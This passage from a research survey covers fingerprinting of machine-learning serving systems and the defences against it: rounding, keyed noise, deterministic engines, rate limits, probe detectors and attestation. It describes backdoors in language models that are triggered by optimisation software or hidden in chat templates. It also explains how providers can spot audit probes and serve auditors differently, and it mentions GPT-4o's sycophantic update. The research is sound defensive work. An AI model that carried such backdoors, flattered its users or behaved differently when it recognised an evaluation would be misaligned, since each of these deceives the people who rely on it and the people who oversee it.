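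An attacker needs very little information for this switch, since most operators use one of a few number formats. The researchers also built switches that respond to the order of addition, which require much more information. They tested these switches in eight environments, covering each combination of two software frameworks, two kinds of hardware (ordinary processors and graphics cards) and two batch sizes (one and ten). The most sensitive switch activated in five environments. With PyTorch on a graphics card, it activated for single inputs but not for batches of ten. Another switch activated in only one environment. The hardest switch to detect, which every verifier missed, never activated.

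In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built backdoors triggered by the choice of graphics card. They adjusted an image classifier until a chosen picture lay almost exactly on the border between two classes. Then they rearranged the model's weights or flipped five bits in them until two cards gave the picture different labels. This worked in at least 94 per cent of attempts for almost every pair of cards. On one model, an Nvidia A100 and a virtual machine using part of an A100 gave identical results, so no backdoor could make them label the picture differently.

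The researchers could also make one type of card misbehave while four others behaved normally, with success rates between 64 and 99 per cent. To do this, an attacker has to know which card the victim uses in production. Even then, an unexpected batch size disabled the backdoor in some cases and had almost no effect in others.

An attacker needs to know less about the software when the backdoor's trigger is less precise. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes a backdoor in language models that activates when the operator uses software that speeds up the model's calculations. It reports a success rate of 73.8 per cent in the original configuration and 72.8 per cent after a change of compiler mode. The attack also survived changes in batch size and in the text placed around the prompt. The attacker mainly has to know that the operator optimises the model at all.

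The serving software does not matter for some attacks. Public language models often come with a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in this template. Across three models and four engines, including vLLM and SGLang, the attack's success rate differed on average by less than 5 per cent from its rate with the reference engine. The template runs before the engine starts its calculations, so the attacker would gain nothing by fingerprinting the engine.

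### Details that attackers may already know

The main objection to the second premise is that attackers often have little to discover. Operators tend to keep default settings, and much of the code is public. Quiring and colleagues point out that the libraries offer a limited number of scaling configurations. In their Chimera paper, Möller and colleagues say that an attacker usually knows which backends a standard framework can use, and that secrecy is a poor defence because operators rarely treat this information as confidential.

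Google had published Magika, and Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the same version. To confirm this, they only had to send several files through Gmail and see that it behaved like the public model. They then attacked it with full knowledge of the model's weights.

However, Gmail also had rules based on file names. It sent a malicious file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified the contents. The researchers had to remove the ending before their altered file could get through. Magika's published code doesn't contain these rules, so an attacker has to discover them by observing Gmail.

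An attacker who guessed the most common setting among the four cloud services that Xiao and colleagues studied would have been right about two of them, which gives a rough idea of how well guessing works. Defaults also change between releases, as torchvision's did in 2024, and public code doesn't reveal the batch size or number of processor cores in use.

Even a complete list of common settings doesn't tell the attacker which one a service uses, but it greatly reduces the probing needed to find out, as the experiments on Hugging Face models showed. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against long investigations than against a few quick tests.

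### One input for several pipelines

An attacker who has a list of likely pipelines can also try to build an input that works on all of them. Croft and colleagues did this by calculating each change to a photograph from nine versions of the preprocessing at once, five with different face detectors and four with different resizing. Against a system that used OpenCV's detector, the LowKey attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time when prepared this way, up from 66 per cent when prepared only for the MTCNN detector.

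When the attacker had guessed the detector correctly, the combined attack was weaker than the ordinary one. LowKey alters a photograph to minimize the system's similarity score between it and the original. The ordinary version reached −0.58 and the combined one only −0.17. Both still succeeded every time, so an attacker loses little by preparing for several detectors if the system has a lenient threshold. The researchers took the detectors for the combined attack from the same software package as those in the test, and a private detector might behave differently.

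This approach works less well when pipelines need conflicting changes. An image-scaling attack, for example, can cover only a few output sizes. The face recognition attack spreads its changes over the whole face, and one pattern can work on many resizers.

The pictures by Zhao and colleagues, which carry text in their broad shading, don't require a list of pipelines. The researchers used one public model to select suitable training images and didn't adjust the finished pictures to the four commercial targets. At 64 pixels, success rates were similar for all four, between 54 and 63 per cent. The researchers shrank the pictures themselves before sending them, so this result doesn't show how well the pictures would work with the services' own preprocessing.

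### The price of probing and the price of guessing

The third and fourth premises are well supported for image preprocessors. Sitawarin and colleagues allowed 5,000 queries for each adversarial picture, and even their slowest kind of search, for an arbitrary resizing setting, took about an eighth of that number on average.

Extra queries don't make up for missing knowledge. The researchers let QEBA use up to 50,000 queries per picture, but without the knowledge it made little progress after about 10,000 and never matched the informed version. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the informed version needed a change 4.5 to 4.8 times smaller at every query budget. A better attack algorithm didn't make up for the missing knowledge either. The weakest informed attack in this test, Sign-OPT, needed a change of 5.8, while the best uninformed one needed 16.5.

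An attacker who can make fewer queries gains less from this knowledge. Against JPEG compression, the informed attack was 1.1 times better with 500 queries per picture, compared with 2.5 times beyond 10,000. Identifying the compression level takes about 70 queries, so someone who wants to alter a single picture with 500 queries would use about a seventh of them to improve the attack by about a tenth.

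Zeeshan and Satti report an uninformed attack on Gemini that took even fewer calls, about 12 to 16 per trial. But they also report that a successful attack took an average of 23 to 32 rounds, and their method sends the picture to the model in every round. The two sets of figures can't both be right, so they don't show that guessing takes fewer calls than fingerprinting.

For numerical libraries and serving engines, probing is harder to justify. Identifying a language model's engine from randomly chosen words may take over a thousand messages and millions of replies from reference systems. An attacker who wants to exploit a published security hole could instead try the known exploit for each likely engine, which takes a handful of requests. A failed attempt may crash the server or alert its operator, but the operator may also notice the thousand messages that fingerprinting requires.

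## Hiding the software and blocking the probes

An operator can make fingerprinting harder by returning less detail, obscuring the small differences between systems, or restricting outsiders' queries. These measures don't fix the software's weaknesses. Keeping the settings of a weak resizer secret, for example, protects it only until somebody works them out. A resizer that averages every pixel stops an attacker from hiding a complete picture, even if they know which library it comes from.

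### Returning less detail

An operator loses very little by withholding or rounding scores. Some customers use the scores, for instance to pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer, but they rarely need them to eight digits. The method Zhang and colleagues used on language models can't work without scores, and rounding an image classifier's scores hides almost every difference between processors on ordinary pictures.

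An attacker with a copy of the model can get around both measures with boundary samples, which need only a label. Rounding creates more thresholds, because 0.98749999 becomes 0.987 and 0.98750001 becomes 0.988. The attacker can adjust a picture until its score is so close to a threshold that a difference in the eighth decimal place changes the third. Neither measure stops the text-based method of Wimbauer and colleagues or hides a crop or a resizer.

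### Random noise

Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the scores, which they expect to have almost no downside, or adding random noise to the inputs, which could make the model's answers worse, but they tested neither defense.

A rough calculation shows what noise in the scores could achieve. In an earlier example, two types of processor recognised a shirt with confidences that differed by 0.00000002. Suppose the operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, which no customer would notice. To reduce the standard error to half the difference between the processors, an attacker would have to average

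(10<sup>−5</sup> / 10<sup>−8</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = 1,000,000 scores.

Language models need much stronger noise, because rounding can shift a word's score by 0.125 or more. Noise large enough to cover such a shift also changes some of the words. Wimbauer and colleagues accept this and propose adding enough noise to the model's parameters or input to flip the answers to several of their yes-or-no questions. They think most everyday applications could tolerate the noise, but that medical decision support and safety-critical control might not. They give no figures for the amount of noise or the loss of accuracy.

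Noise may not stop an attacker who repeats each prompt, since this was usually enough to identify the serving engine under ordinary sampling, even at a temperature of 0.9. Noise also prevents customers from getting repeatable answers by setting the temperature to zero, as many do for code generation and for AI agents that use other software.

### Noise with a secret key

Möller and colleagues designed a kind of noise that keeps answers repeatable. The operator chooses a secret *s*, and a random number generator computes the noise from *s* and the input *x*. The classifier then returns

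*h*(*x*) = argmax<sub>*k*</sub> *f*(*x* + ζ<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*, *s*))<sub>*k*</sub>,

which is the class *k* with the highest score after the program has added noise ζ of size *d*, measured in ULP. The same picture always gets the same noise and therefore the same label. An attacker learns nothing by sending it again, and can't compute the noise without the secret.

The researchers built this defence against Chimera examples, the pictures that get different labels on different numerical libraries. These pictures lie in small regions where the libraries' results differ, so the noise only has to be large enough to push a picture out of its region. The researchers set *d* to 1,000 ULP for pictures of clothing and 100,000 ULP for CIFAR-10. The attacker in the test knew everything except the secret and practised with their own secret.

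| Pictures and backends | Success without the noise (per cent) | Success with the noise (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, all backends | 19.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two CPU backends | 18.0 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, cuBLAS and a CPU backend | 95.3 | 0 |

The noise did not reduce the models' accuracy. The researchers also tried training the models to resist adversarial inputs, but this didn't protect them well enough. This training moves the border between two classes, but a gap remains between one library's border and another's.

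Möller and colleagues tested keyed noise only against Chimera examples, not against fingerprinting. The noise should stop an attacker from matching scores digit for digit with a reference system, because the attacker can't reproduce the exact input that the model received. But changing one pixel by one grey level produces new noise, so an attacker could send many such variants and compare average scores instead. The experiments don't show how many variants this would take.

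Keyed noise is also far too weak to hide a resizer. Noise of 100,000 ULP changes a bright pixel by about one and a half grey levels, whereas one resizer can turn a spot black and another can turn the same spot white. The researchers tested only image classifiers. For language models, an operator would have to add the noise to the model's internal numbers, because words can't change by a few ULP.

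### Making every system compute alike

If all systems gave exactly the same answers, there would be nothing to fingerprint. Several projects are working towards this, mostly for other reasons. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that outsiders can check step by step. It distinguishes two often-confused goals, determinism (the same result every time on the same machine) and reproducibility (the same result on different hardware as well).

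Serving engines have so far concentrated on determinism. After Thinking Machines Lab published its batch-invariant programs in 2025, vLLM and SGLang added modes based on the same idea. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* recommends the mode for debugging, reinforcement learning and consistent testing, and doesn't mention concealment.

These modes don't yet work in every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran the same prompts under different conditions and checked whether the models' scores matched bit for bit. The tests varied the batch, how the engine split a long prompt, whether it read a word as part of the prompt or generated it, and whether it reused stored results. The table shows the number of matches for Google's Gemma3-4B on one Nvidia H200.

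| Engine and mode | Batch (of 296) | Splitting (of 90) | Reading or generating (of 384) | Reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
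| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

With Llama3.1-8B, by contrast, three of the four special modes matched every time. Vosti, the researchers' own engine, chooses its programs once, when it starts, and never adapts them to the load. The researchers used software to prove that Vosti's scheduling and stored results can't change a request's scores.

Determinism slows a service down because the engine can't pick the fastest method for each batch. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured one generation step for 32 requests to a large Qwen model, which took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary programs and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Their alternative took 32.6 milliseconds. It keeps most of the fast programs, but processes each prompt alone and then always generates at full batch size, filling empty places with dummy entries. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of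 eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch's output fell by 56 per cent. It suggests that this may be why operators mostly limit the mode to debugging and verification.

An operator who accepts the slowdown may even make the hardware easier to identify, since repeatable answers leave its fingerprint intact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that each of seven types of Nvidia card gave identical internal results across ten repetitions. Results also matched between two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, and differed only between generations of chip design. Zhao and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't extend to other hardware or other versions of the software.

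Hiding the hardware requires different cards to produce identical results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents a method that achieved this for a model's linear layers, its large matrix multiplications, on three generations of Nvidia cards. The three cards that Wimbauer and colleagues told apart belong to the same generations, so they might merge into one equivalence class if every other step of the computation also produced identical results. Whether the method works across manufacturers is an open problem.

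Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical language model scores on ARM and x86-64 processors, two families with different instruction sets. In a test with an image segmentation model, the whole-number version selected the same 65,536-pixel mask as a floating-point version, but their raw scores differed by up to 0.049. An attacker who sees the raw scores could easily tell that an operator uses whole-number arithmetic, but not which processor runs it.

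A standard system hides an operator only if many others use it, because a lone adopter's unusual answers would identify it. If every operator used the same system, attackers could not tell them apart by fingerprinting, but they would no longer need to, because an exploit that worked against one service would probably work against all. Wimbauer and colleagues consider a single standard unrealistic because operators have different budgets, speed requirements and model sizes.

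### Randomising the preprocessing

An operator can also vary the preprocessing from one upload to the next. Suppose a service shrinks pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and then crops a random 224 by 224 square. There are 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions, and only the central 192 by 192 pixels appear in every crop. The method Sitawarin and colleagues used rejects a guess after one changed label, so it would reject every fixed crop, including those of the right size. The attacker would have to repeat each test and estimate how often the label changes.

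This slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, because they can prepare an input that works for most positions. Researchers did so against the malware filter that reads bytes from hidden positions.

Choosing a resizer at random gives even less protection. If a service picks one of four for each upload and a hidden picture works with only one, the attack succeeds a quarter of the time. An attacker who uploads the picture ten times has a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once, whereas using a safe resizer every time blocks all ten uploads. If the service derived its choice from the picture and a secret key, uploading the same picture again wouldn't help, but the attacker could change one unimportant pixel before each attempt.

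Randomness also lowers accuracy, as Quiring and colleagues showed with their random filter. An honest user who uploads the same picture twice may get two different answers.

### Limiting the number of queries

Wimbauer and colleagues regard rate limits as the easiest defence to introduce without making a service much less useful. If a chat service allowed 50 messages a day, sending their 113 prompts at temperature zero would take three days. At higher temperatures, the 1,100 to 2,300 messages would take 22 to 46 days. An attacker with 46 accounts could send them all in one day, and the researchers acknowledge this weakness.

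They also suggest limiting prompt length. This would block the long texts that reveal how an engine splits its work, but would hardly help with a model such as Llama-3.2, for which short questions are almost enough.

Rate limits do little to stop attackers from identifying image preprocessing. Finding a crop size takes about 52 queries, or two days under the same limit. Rate limits hinder the search for an adversarial input far more, since it can take 5,000 queries per picture. But an attacker who has a copy of the model and has identified the preprocessing can run that search on a reference system and upload only the result.

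### Recognising a series of probes

An operator can look for suspicious patterns in queries instead of counting them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries and checking whether a new one resembles too many of them. Attacks that search for an adversarial input send long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do.

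Their detector converts every picture into a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar lists. It then measures the average distance from the new picture's list to the 50 closest earlier lists. If the distance is too small, the service closes the account. The researchers set the limit so that one in a thousand ordinary pictures would trigger a false alarm, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate.

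In tests on CIFAR-10, two hard-label attacks both eventually succeeded, but one set off the detector 288 times on average and the other 6,377 times. The attacker would need a new account after each detection. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, which is almost as early as possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. Attackers can disguise their queries by rotating, shifting or brightening each picture before sending it. In tests of one attack, rotation reduced the success rate to 7 per cent, and the detector still went off 198 times.

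Later work was more sceptical, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

Fingerprinting is harder to detect in this way because it needs fewer queries. If an attacker splits 52 queries between two accounts, neither account sends the 50 earlier queries that the detector needs. The yes-or-no questions used to fingerprint language models come from a public collection and have little in common. Repeating each one 50 times would look suspicious, but the attacker can spread the repetitions over several accounts too.

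### Recognising a single probe

A probe may also be recognisable on its own. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when the provider is the dishonest party. A company gives its image classifier to a hosting provider and wants to know whether the provider has secretly altered it. The company sends specially made pictures whose labels are likely to change if anyone tampers with the model. A provider that recognises these pictures can answer them with the original model and use the altered one for everyone else.

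The researchers proved that pictures of this kind can't be both sensitive to tampering and inconspicuous. In their experiments, tampering with the model changed the labels of 49 per cent of the probes made with one method and 7 per cent of ordinary pictures. A provider can run each query through the original model and an altered one, and flag the query if the labels differ. This rule catches 49 per cent of those probes and clears 93 per cent of ordinary pictures, for an average accuracy of 71 per cent. In general, if the two rates of change differ by Δ, the best possible detector has an average accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2.

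Practical detectors did much better because they also used other traces of how the probes were made. Hoque and colleagues trained random forests on the model's scores and internal values for three kinds of classifier and three sets of pictures. When the provider knew which method the company used, the detectors caught 96 to 100 per cent of the probes and wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of ordinary pictures on average. The table shows how this affects the company's check.

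| Method for making probes | Labels changed by tampering (per cent) | The same, after the provider filters probes (per cent) | Queries needed for ten changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4 | at most 0.002 | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8 | 0.016 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4 | 0.38 | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8 | 0.61 | 2,589 |
| SSF | 13.0 | 0.010 | 151,400 |
| Ordinary pictures | 7.1 | 7.0 | 221 |

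The last column gives the number of queries needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. After filtering, the company would do better to send ordinary pictures than probes. The main exception was when the provider had trained its detector on a different method from the one the company used. A detector trained on MiSentry missed most PublicCheck probes, so the company needed only 66 queries. The researchers also designed less conspicuous probes, but tampering changed the labels of only 7.2 per cent of them, hardly more than for ordinary pictures.

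The study didn't cover probes that identify serving software, but similar reasoning applies because a useful probe produces different outputs on different systems. An operator of an image classifier could flag every picture whose top two scores are almost equal. Few ordinary pictures lie within a few ULP of a decision boundary, so boundary samples should stand out. The operator could then run the flagged pictures on a different backend, which would mislead the attacker and hardly affect anyone else. This would work less well for a language model, because near-ties between candidate words are common in ordinary conversation.

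### Secrecy as a defence

Möller and colleagues object that operators rarely treat their choice of software as confidential. Another problem is that there are few possibilities to guess from. The 30 configurations in the experiments by Wimbauer and colleagues amount to less than 5 bits of secret information, and the 600 resizing settings that Xiao and colleagues tried amount to just over 9, compared with 128 for a typical encryption key. An operator who suspects that somebody has learned a key can also replace it in seconds, whereas replacing a serving engine or a hall full of graphics cards is slow and expensive.

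Secrecy also has benefits. Möller and colleagues concede that attacks based on rounding differences are much harder for someone who doesn't know the model and the backend. Private software may even rule out fingerprinting, since an attacker can't build a reference system. Delaying an attacker even briefly can help when an operator needs a few days to fix a newly published security hole.

The delay may shrink as reference systems get cheaper. *Hawkeye* (2026) sets out to reproduce the arithmetic of Nvidia's matrix units bit for bit on ordinary processors. If this works for complete models, an attacker could compute a card's fingerprint without renting the card. One person could also publish a collection of fingerprints for others to use.

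Hiding the software therefore only delays attackers, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the operator gives up for it. The operator loses nothing by refusing requests for the software version or omitting output digits that no customer uses. Halving a service's speed or making its answers less reliable isn't worth it, especially if the same effort could go into installing updates and replacing an unsafe resizer.

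### Fingerprints as a check on providers

Concealment also hurts honest users, who may have good reasons to identify the system they are paying for. Zhang and colleagues describe providers who could save money by running a cheaper model on cheaper hardware, or by using cards without the protected mode that keeps a customer's data private. Their method could expose some of these substitutions. They estimate that a customer needs about 60,000 tokens of output for each candidate configuration, which would cost at most about $3 at the prices they quote. A customer who only wants to know the type of card can ignore the other details. In one test with two types of card, the method succeeded at this simpler task 98.5 per cent of the time.

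Auditors also need to identify the system they are testing, because a safety test is useful only if people can tell which system it applied to. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users, but the model's name stayed the same. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

OpenAI's programming interface supplies a code, the system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports on 69,600 of these codes, collected over two months with the same prompt and settings. Each of the six model names tested returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even for a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name, the most common code appeared in only 19 per cent of the answers. OpenAI now lists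 the code as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

An auditor who can't rely on the provider's labels has to compare the system's behaviour over time, which depends on the same differences that the defences are meant to hide. Noise makes a real change harder to notice. A probe detector can't distinguish an attacker from an auditor, and a dishonest provider could use it to give auditors special treatment. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore advise auditors to make their probes look like normal traffic and to vary their accounts and locations, which an attacker would also do to avoid detection.

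Reproducible arithmetic would let an auditor rerun a request on their own computer and expect exactly the same answer, so any difference would reveal an altered model. But the answer would no longer show which hardware produced it, so a customer who had paid for a particular card couldn't check that it was used.

Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss cryptographic attestation. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the processor, which signs each answer together with a record of the exact software and hardware. Any change to the configuration changes the record, and a customer can check the signature without seeing the model. A provider could give these records only to customers and auditors and keep hiding its software from everyone else. However, attestation works only if the provider cooperates and sets it up honestly, and systems for managing the keys at commercial scale don't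 exist yet. A customer whose provider refuses still has to rely on fingerprinting.
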